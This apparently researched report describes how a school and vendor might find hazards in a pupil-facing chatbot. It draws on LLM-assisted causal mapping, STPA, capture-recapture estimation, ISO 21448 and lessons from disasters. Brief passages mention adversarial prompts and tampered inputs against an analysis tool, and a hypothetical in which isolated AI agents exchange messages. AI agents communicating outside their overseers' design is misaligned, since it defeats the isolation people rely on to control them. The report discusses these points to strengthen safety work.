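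A model that works from a transcript uses what a person has already said, so it does not have to invent anyone's experience. Its task is to find each statement that one thing affects another, which is slow when people build causal maps by hand.

In *Integrating AI language models in qualitative research*, Jalali and Akhavan (2024) gave GPT-4 the transcripts of more than 40 interviews about preventing obesity, which they had already used to build a causal map. Over three sessions, with the interviews in a different order each time, GPT-4 identified 31 feedback loops, many of them overlapping. Some of the loops concerned employees who took part in the programmes. The original map had left these loops out because it took the managers' perspective.

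GPT-4 missed the gradual erosion of programmes after their launch, which was central to several loops on the original map. In one loop, it began with time pressure reducing participation, but then continued as if participation had improved people's health. Both errors matter to a team looking for harms, because erosion is slow and easy to overlook, and reversing an effect can make a harmful loop look beneficial.

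"AI-assisted causal mapping: a validation study", published in December 2025, gives more precise figures. Causal Map (2025), which develops mapping software, announced it as the work of two of its own team members, so the company has an interest in the result. The study used 163 statements that expert analysts had already coded by hand, taken from three sources in an evaluation of an agriculture and nutrition programme. GPT-4 had to list every causal claim with a verbatim quotation. People then checked whether each link had the right cause and effect, ran in the right direction, expressed a causal claim and described something real rather than hypothetical.

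Without a list of categories, the model produced 180 links, and 84 per cent met all four criteria in full. With a partial list from the human coders, it produced 172 links, and 87 per cent met all four in full. These percentages measure only how many of the links were right. To check for missed claims, the study only compared the number of links with the number that people had found, because coders can reasonably divide the same passage into more or fewer claims. According to Causal Map, the sample was small and relatively easy, and the rating was informal.

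At 84 per cent accuracy per link, a loop of three links would be fully correct only 59 per cent of the time if errors were independent (0.84³ ≈ 0.59). Many errors may be slight, however. *Soft Measures for Extracting Causal Collective Intelligence* (2024) describes fishermen who reported large numbers of blue mussels on the structures of wind turbines. A model might shorten "turbine structures" to "turbines", or record that the structures reduce the number of mussels. A simple right-or-wrong score counts both as errors, although only the second would mislead anyone. The quotation beside each link lets a person find such a mistake in seconds.

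Two of the validation study's rules would cause trouble for a safety team. The model recorded no plus or minus signs on the arrows, so the team would have to add them to tell reinforcing loops from balancing ones. The model also had instructions to ignore hypotheticals and wishes, which makes sense when evaluating a programme that has already run. But a pupil who says "if I took too many tablets, I wouldn't tell anyone else" is giving a hypothetical that is vital for a school to know. The school would need to keep such statements and label them as fears.

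Omissions can do as much damage as wrong arrows. *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026) compared six first interviews by clinicians with ten by a language model. Both clinicians and the model recorded answers on topics that nobody had raised, and the model did so 2.5 times as often per interview. All of these answers were "no", meaning that the patient did not have the characteristic in question. Nearly all were correct (95 per cent of the model's), but recording "not asked" as "no" hides the few patients for whom the answer was yes. A school should require a quotation for every "no" as well as every "yes", and leave the remaining fields blank.

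*Using NLP to create preliminary causal system maps* (2025) proposes extracting links from journal papers instead, to use evidence that stakeholders may not know about. Such a map can include only what researchers have chosen to study, and Silva's survey of conference papers showed how much researchers can leave out. The school could compare this map with one from its own interviews and investigate any harmful link that appears on only one.

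### Filling in the tables of a hazard analysis

STPA suits automation better than an open interview does because it follows fixed steps and applies the same questions to every control action. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) presents a framework in which a language model drafts each step and people supervise. Its example is an app that recommends walking trails, based on an existing assistant inside ChatGPT.

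GPT-4o helped identify 20 stakeholders, including indirect ones such as local businesses. It then suggested what each stakeholder valued, which gave 145 losses, and suggested 1,159 hazards that might lead to those losses. Generating the hazards took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. The model then merged the hazards into 50, with a person deciding how finely to distinguish them.

Hong and colleagues found the model useful for exploring widely and for working through checklists. They say they would not have anticipated many of the hazards without such a systematic analysis. One example is that the app might recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas or in dangerous conditions. The model also proposed 10 to 15 safeguards for each hazard they explored.

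People still had to decide which stakeholders to include, how far to merge the hazards, which hazards deserved attention, and which safeguards were worth their cost. Hong and colleagues chose three hazards to address: poor personalisation, no monitoring dashboard, and no way for users to withdraw consent. They left out dangerous conditions, the hazard most likely to kill a walker. The choice was illustrative, but it shows how much the analysis depends on a step the model does not perform.

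When they examined their own design, they noticed that nothing ensured anyone would look at the dashboard, so they added automatic alerts, a process for removing false alarms, and a person to check in with the operator every month. This was probably the most valuable part of the exercise, because it corrected a safeguard that would have looked complete on paper.

The paper argues a position and does not test whether the analysis was complete, either against a list by experienced analysts or against later accidents. Some entries also add little. The loss "inaccuracy of information" merely negates the value "accuracy of information", and the missing dashboard is the absence of a solution rather than a danger. A large number of entries can therefore include a good deal of rewording.

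### Who checks the tool?

A program that drafts hazard analyses can contribute to an accident, for instance by citing a safety standard that does not exist. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) therefore applies STPA to such a tool. The controllers include the language model, the automatic checks on its output and the engineer on call. The hazards include a report released with unresolved errors and a tampered system description that steers the whole analysis.

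They derived 29 rules from this, 21 for the text of an analysis and eight for the system around it. One rule requires a log of every call to the model. Another blocks the finished report until it passes the checks, unless an engineer gives a written reason for releasing it anyway.

On 20 adversarial prompts that were not used to write the rules, the 21 rules for the text raised the average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest did not produce a similar gain. Tetteh and colleagues also ran the tool on its own design to see which rules the analysis would produce. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4, working together, recovered 18 of the 21 text rules and all eight of the other rules. A weaker pair of models recovered 12 of the text rules and three of the others.

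The second result is harder to interpret because the software counted a rule as recovered if the text contained certain patterns of words. A match shows that the subject came up, but not that the analysis of it was sound. Tetteh and colleagues also report that an early experiment seemed to show a jump to full coverage, but the jump disappeared when they repeated the experiment with fixed settings, which shows that a single run can be misleading.

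Their tool does prevent the model from silently skipping a question. It creates an empty slot for each pairing of a control action with one of STPA's four types of unsafe action, and the model must fill the slot or justify leaving it out. But the model lists the controllers in an earlier step that has no such slots, and the tool creates none for controllers missing from that list.

### When the list is too long to read

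Hong and colleagues write that their analysis quickly became unmanageable. Reading 1,159 hazards at two minutes each would take nearly 39 hours, so two dollars' worth of output would take a working week to review. The professionals who tried AHA! made the same complaint, that it may replace the work of thinking of harms with the demanding work of reviewing them. A tired reviewer may approve the last few hundred hazards without properly considering them.

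A long list can be useful. One of those professionals thought that 700 legal problems on a page might persuade an executive to pay for more lawyers. But a long list can persuade people even when its entries are poor, and a developer who has seen several inflated lists will take the next one less seriously.

Merging entries shortens a list but can hide differences between them. The trail app's list has a single entry for sensitive areas and dangerous conditions, although the first concerns harm to plants and wildlife, the second concerns harm to walkers, and they need different safeguards. Automatic ranking also involves a choice of values. In the network study, favouring the best-connected stakeholders gave the highest combined score for qualities such as plausibility and severity, while favouring those who bridged groups gave the most novelty. Buçinca and colleagues advise caution about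 letting software prioritise harms, and one of their interviewees asked "whose values" a severity score would reflect.

It is better to limit the list of hazards before generating it. The trail app had about eight hazards for each loss. At that rate, if pupils, parents and the nurse first chose the ten losses they fear most, a model would produce about 80 hazards, which two people could read in an afternoon. The two readers could then check a random sample of hazards for the remaining losses. Any serious hazard in the sample would show that ten losses were too few.

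### When the assistant has the same blind spots

If the school's chatbot and the assistant that analyses it run on the same model, they may fail in the same places. If the chatbot does not recognise a slang word for tablets, the assistant is unlikely to list that word as one the chatbot might miss. This is the same shared cause as in the fault tree, but here it affects the analysis as well as the safeguards.

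Suppose the chatbot misreads 40 kinds of message from pupils in danger. An assistant that finds nine in ten of them would miss four. But if 20 of the 40 involve slang that neither program recognises, the assistant finds none of those and 18 of the other 20, so it misses 22. The vendor might still believe the assistant catches 90 per cent, because the vendor measured that figure on messages its own engineers had written.

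Using models from several companies should help, but not as much as if the models were independent, because they learn from much of the same text. Agreement between them is also hard to measure. Tetteh and colleagues found that an early version of their tool reported complete disagreement when two models gave different names to the same controller. Comparing meanings instead of wording raised the measured agreement by 43 to 61 percentage points. Even if the models agreed perfectly, they could all be making the same mistake.

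A vendor can test whether the assistant shares the chatbot's blind spots. It can collect conversations that the chatbot handled badly, ask the assistant for a list of hazards without showing it those conversations, and count how many of the failures the list covers. It can then do the same with failures from a chatbot built on an unrelated model. If the assistant covers noticeably fewer failures from the vendor's chatbot than from the other one, the vendor needs a different kind of reviewer, such as the nurse and two pupils with a page of real messages.

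## How can a team tell what it has missed, before and after release?

No interview, causal map, hazard analysis or language model can prove that a list of hazards is complete. To prove it, a team would have to show that every state outside the list is harmless, but it can examine only the states somebody has thought of. Formal logic has the same limit, because van Lamsweerde and Letier's test of whether a list of obstacles is complete relies on what the team already knows about the world.

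A good record after release does not prove that a system is safe either. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Unsafe at any AUC*, which draws lessons for AI from disasters such as Chernobyl. A small trial without incidents, like a short test without failures, rules out only large risks. If 50 pupils use the chatbot for a term and none comes to serious harm, the school can be 95 per cent confident only that the risk to each pupil is below about 6 per cent. In a school of 1,000, that could still mean serious harm to nearly 60 pupils.

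### When to stop looking

Interviewers often stop when several interviews in a row produce no new themes, but they may still have missed a danger that few pupils would mention. If one pupil in 20 would mention a particular danger, five interviews would all miss it 77 per cent of the time (0.95⁵), and ten would miss it 60 per cent of the time. The school would need 59 interviews for a 95 per cent chance of hearing about it at least once. Themes also run out quickly when the questions are narrow, so the team should change the questions or the interviewer before concluding that pupils have nothing more to tell.

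STPA has a clearer end point. The analyst checks each control action against four types of unsafe action, so a control structure with 12 actions gives 48 combinations. The analysis is finished when each combination has an entry or a reason for having none. But it doesn't cover actions missing from the control structure, and a full table doesn't show that the analyst has considered every context. "The chatbot sends a pupil to the nurse" takes up one row, but the nurse may be ill, away on a school trip, or related to the pupil.

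A team can also stop once it has heard from every stakeholder group, but this rule can miss differences within a group. One confident 17-year-old is enough to represent "pupils" under this rule, though he may know nothing about being 11 and friendless. People also learn things after the interview, so a parent who had no worries in September may have several by June.

The school can apply all three rules and also report how much the last round of work added. The head teacher learns more from "Five more interviews produced one new hazard, a minor one" than from "we have finished". In Özesmi's study of the dam, each interview was still adding about three new items by the last map, so there was probably more to find.

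### Estimating what two teams missed

Biologists estimate how many animals live in an area by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The method is called capture-recapture. According to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, researchers introduced it to software inspection in 1992 to estimate how many faults the inspectors had not found. If one inspector finds n₁ faults, another finds n₂, and m are common to both, the estimated total is

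N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose that two teams analyse the school's chatbot separately. One finds 30 hazards, the other finds 24, and 12 are common to both. The second team found 12 of the first team's 30, or 40 per cent. If it found 40 per cent of all hazards, its 24 imply a total of

30 × 24 / 12 = 60

Together the teams found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 different hazards, so about 18 remain.

Suppose instead that both teams took the same training course, so they look in the same places. They still find 30 and 24 hazards, but 20 are common to both. The estimated total falls to 30 × 24 / 20 = 36. The teams have found 34 different hazards, fewer than before, and there would be only two left by this estimate. If there are really 60, then 26 remain.

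Separate training does not fully solve this, because some hazards are easier to find than others. Suppose 30 of the 60 hazards are obvious and 30 are subtle, and each team has an 80 per cent chance of finding each obvious hazard but only a 10 per cent chance of finding each subtle one. On average, each team finds 27 hazards, and both teams find about 19.5 of the same ones. The estimated total is 27 × 27 / 19.5 ≈ 37, even though neither team influenced the other. A hazard that neither team could ever find, perhaps because neither spoke to the nurse, does not affect the estimate.

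The estimate can also be too high. If pupils and engineers notice almost entirely different hazards, they might have only three in common, and the formula would give 240. Somebody also has to decide which hazards are the same. In the original example, a judge who accepts only eight of the 12 matches raises the estimate from 60 to 90.

### How well the estimate worked in software inspection

Briand, El Emam and colleagues tested several versions of the method on requirements documents with known defects in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*. The inspectors were software professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, who worked alone and followed no set reading technique. They inspected four documents in two rounds, with changes between the rounds, so the researchers treated the results as coming from eight documents. For each document,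 the researchers formed every possible group of two or more inspectors, estimated the number of defects from each group's results, and compared the estimate with the actual number.

The estimates were usually too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no version was accurate enough, and the estimates could be far too low. Even the best version for three inspectors had a median error of more than 27 per cent. With four or five inspectors, the versions that allow some defects to be harder to find than others had median errors of 5 to 16 per cent.

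Briand and colleagues recommend one of these, the jackknife estimator. In its simplest form, it uses the number of different defects found, D, the number that only one person found, f, and the number of inspectors, k:

N = D + f × (k − 1) / k

If four people find 40 different hazards and 16 of those appear on only one person's list, the estimated total is 40 + 16 × 3/4 = 52.

Attempts to correct the remaining error had mixed results. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, by Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, improved the estimates by sorting faults into groups and applying a correction based on experience. But according to Briand and colleagues, the inspectors in that experiment were looking for spelling and grammar mistakes. *A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content* (2000) tried to correct estimates using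 the errors from earlier inspections, and found that this approach had theoretical limits, which the data confirmed.

A team can also plant defects and count how many the inspectors find. If they find eight of ten planted defects, they may have found about 80 per cent of the real ones. Briand and colleagues cite the objection that planted defects tend to be much easier to find than real ones. The vendor would have the same difficulty, because engineers can plant only hazards they have already imagined.

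A school's hazards are harder to count than the defects in a 17-page document, so the school should not expect its estimate to be as accurate as NASA's. Still, if two teams with similar training find few of the same hazards, many probably remain undiscovered. Substantial overlap is reassuring only if the teams had different backgrounds, and even then both may have missed the same subtle hazards.

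### Known and unknown scenarios on the road

Car engineers have a standard for dangers that nobody has listed yet, ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization, 2022). It applies to driving systems that can be hazardous even when nothing is broken. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) lists incomplete requirements and technical limitations as causes that the standard covers. For example, the designers may have left an uncommon road sign out of the specification, or automatic brakes may mistake a sign for a car. The standard calls the circumstances that set off such behaviour a triggering condition.

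The standard divides driving scenarios into four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The car brakes for stopped traffic in clear weather | The car brakes hard for a sign that it mistakes for another car |
| Unknown | Nobody has considered the situation, but the car would cope | Nobody has considered the situation, and the car would behave dangerously |

Engineers search for unknown hazardous scenarios by driving test cars and by varying conditions in simulations, systematically or at random. When a test reveals one, they can improve the car or restrict where people may use it, then test again until the scenario is no longer hazardous or its probability is acceptably low.

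A team cannot find every unknown scenario this way, so the standard also requires evidence that the risk from those it misses is acceptable. The team sets an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum accident rate derived from traffic statistics, and a testable target, such as a number of hours without hazardous behaviour. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) notes that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but none for measuring how many hazardous scenarios there are or how probable they are.

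Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, stress that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios, not their risk, which also depends on how often they occur and how much harm they do. Suppose, for example, that a car behaves dangerously once in 1,000 hours. If a single scenario causes all of this, a test of 10,000 hours will almost certainly reveal it, and fixing it removes the danger. But if the cause is 1,000 scenarios that each occur once in a million hours, the same test will reveal about ten of them, and fixing those reduces the danger by only 1 per cent.

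### How far this carries over to a chatbot

The four areas apply to a chatbot without change. The Friday night example was in the unknown hazardous area until somebody thought of it. The statistical part is harder to apply to a chatbot because it depends on the car's operational design domain, the conditions in which the system should work. A manufacturer can limit a driving system to motorways in dry weather and then test it on a representative sample of those journeys.

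*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) argues that a general-purpose model has too many applications for anyone to evaluate its risks without such limits. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) similarly observes that it is hard to assure the safety of these systems in every task, because people use them for many tasks that were not anticipated. A sample of last year's conversations also does not represent next year's if pupils find new uses, whereas traffic changes more slowly.

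The tester also has to recognise a failure. A crash is obvious, but the same warm reply at midnight may help one girl and draw another further from her friends. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) points out that developers of narrow AI can calculate accuracy on a task fixed in advance, while open-ended outputs have no settled standard of correctness. A chatbot's replies have no measure like accidents per kilometre that a team could use to set an acceptable failure rate.

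Khlaaf proposes defining operating conditions for AI systems as well. The school could specify pupils aged 11 to 18, homework in eight subjects, and hours when an adult is on duty. That would make testing manageable, but pupils would still confide in the chatbot. When a car leaves its permitted conditions, it hands control back to the driver or moves to a safer state. The chatbot could likewise stop chatting and put the pupil in touch with an adult, but it would first have to recognise that the conversation was no longer about homework.

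The school should also consider deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use, which the ISO standard excludes. A pupil who disguises a starvation diet as cookery homework might fall under that exclusion, but she is among the people the school most needs to protect.

### What should reopen the requirements

ISO added a section on the period after release to the 2022 edition. Manufacturers have to decide before release how they will monitor cars in use. Reichenbächer and colleagues explain that a newly discovered hazard or triggering condition, or a change in an assumption such as the traffic rules, may require a new evaluation of the risk. A school could agree on a similar list with its vendor:

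| Event | Example | What to re-examine |
|---|---|---|
| Incident or near miss | The duty teacher misses a call about an overdose | Every safeguard that relies on that call |
| Complaint | A mother writes that the chatbot talked her son out of joining a club | The list of losses, and whom the team asked |
| New use | Pupils paste in group chats and ask who is right | The operating conditions, and the interests of the friends in those chats |
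| Model update | The vendor replaces the language model in March | Every test result from the old model |
| Failed domain assumption | The nurse's hours fall from three mornings to two | Every requirement that relies on her |

The contract has to require the vendor to announce model updates, because the school may not notice them. The team has to repeat the old tests after an update, but that isn't enough, because the new model may behave in ways those tests don't cover. Someone also has to check on a fixed date whether each assumption still holds. If the team has kept a traceable record, it can look up which requirements depend on the nurse.

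Monitoring can also show that the team's original risk estimate was wrong. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) lists checking the accuracy of the estimate made at release as one purpose of monitoring under ISO 21448. Suppose the school recorded an estimate in August of at most two missed emergencies a year. If there have been three by Christmas, repairing each fault is not enough, because the reasoning behind the estimate was probably wrong, and any other estimates based on it are also in doubt.

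### How one incident changes the diagrams

In an invented near miss, a pupil tells the chatbot at eleven on a Sunday night that she has taken a lot of tablets. The chatbot gives her the emergency number, but she does not ring it. The scanning program phones the duty teacher, who sees its number and ignores the call because the program has already phoned him 14 times that month about short stories and song lyrics. The girl has also messaged a friend, whose mother calls an ambulance.

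The vendor's first proposal is to make the scanner more sensitive, so that it calls sooner. The team adds the incident and this proposal to the causal map:

| Cause | Effect | Sign | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of the scanner | False alarms | + | The call log, though nobody has compared two settings |
| False alarms | Ignored calls | + | The teacher's account |
| Ignored calls | Delay before an adult helps | + | The incident |
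| Delay before an adult helps | Sensitivity of the scanner | + | The vendor's proposal |
| Withdrawal from friends | Delay before an adult helps | + | A friend raised the alarm this time |

The top four arrows form a reinforcing loop. A more sensitive scanner would produce more false alarms, teachers would ignore more calls, and the next delay would prompt the vendor to increase the sensitivity again. The last arrow changes the importance of withdrawal. The map had treated it only as a social harm, but a pupil with no friends would also have had nobody to message.

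The control structure needs a different change because it had an arrow from the scanning program to the teacher but none back, so the program could not detect that nobody had answered. The unsafe control action was stopping after one call. A new specification could require the program to ring the next adult on a list if nobody accepts the call within two minutes. The domain assumption then changes from "the duty teacher answers" to "at least one of three adults answers". The school can check this with a monthly test call, but three teachers at the same staff party may all miss a call.

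One incident proves that a sequence of events can happen, but not that it is common. The team should look through the call log for other unanswered calls before it decides how strong the new arrows are. Events elsewhere can also reveal missing arrows. For instance, if another company found that AI agents it had meant to isolate were exchanging messages, any team that runs several agents should check whether its own diagrams leave out a link between them.

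### Why known warnings go unheeded

Finding a hazard does not ensure that anybody acts on it. According to Kroll and colleagues, people knew about the dangers behind many famous disasters before they happened. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a few engineers repeatedly warned that a launch below the rockets' designed temperature range was more likely to fail. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called one of the causes the "normalization of deviance", in which an organisation comes to accept a fault as normal because it has had no visible consequences. The duty teacher's 14 false alarms had a similar effect on him.

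When organisations find evidence of a risk, they sometimes change the evidence instead of their plans. Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran a stress test that revealed a vulnerability to rising interest rates, then changed core assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, which set off the run that destroyed it. Kroll and colleagues attribute the changed assumptions to a culture that rejected information threatening growth. They also list time pressure, rewards for releasing products, and the habit of blaming operators. For example, after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver, although the automated system had also failed to identify the victim.

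Critics therefore need more than a right to speak. Kroll and colleagues argue that they need protected channels, standing, and the power to affect a decision. Appointing a devil's advocate has little effect if colleagues regard the objections as part of a procedure. Documents may not help either, since a lot of irrelevant paperwork can be worse than none. The most important factor is whether the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat certain concerns as decisive, so that staff do not have to win the same argument each time.

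Kroll and colleagues borrow the idea of an "error budget", a permitted amount of failure, from the engineers who keep large websites running. A service that promises to be available 99.9 per cent of the time may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If it exceeds that, the team delays new features. Managers can often overrule the delay, but they have to explain why in a written review afterwards. The school could set a similar rule for its monthly test calls. If two calls went unanswered in one term, the chatbot would close at ten every night until someone had fixed the cause. The budget should count failed tests rather than ignored pupils, because ignoring even one pupil is unacceptable.

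The website example may be a favourable case, because a company loses money whenever its site is down, while a vendor may lose nothing when a pupil withdraws from her friends. Kroll and colleagues expect voluntary commitments to fail where safety conflicts with a company's interests, and think pressure must then come from outside, for instance from regulation. A school can apply some of that pressure by putting the closing rule in the contract.

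The evidence for these measures is weaker than the stories suggest. Histories of disasters include the warnings that proved right, but seldom the ones that other organisations ignored without consequences. They therefore cannot show how many useful systems would have been stopped if every warning had been enough to stop one, which is a reason to agree on a short list of concerns that are enough. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that few studies have examined whether documentation or similar practices make AI systems safer. They also reject questions about disasters from hypothetical future AI, largely because these draw attention away from present harms. This is hard to reconcile with their own warning that organisations underestimate risk when they fail to imagine what could go wrong.
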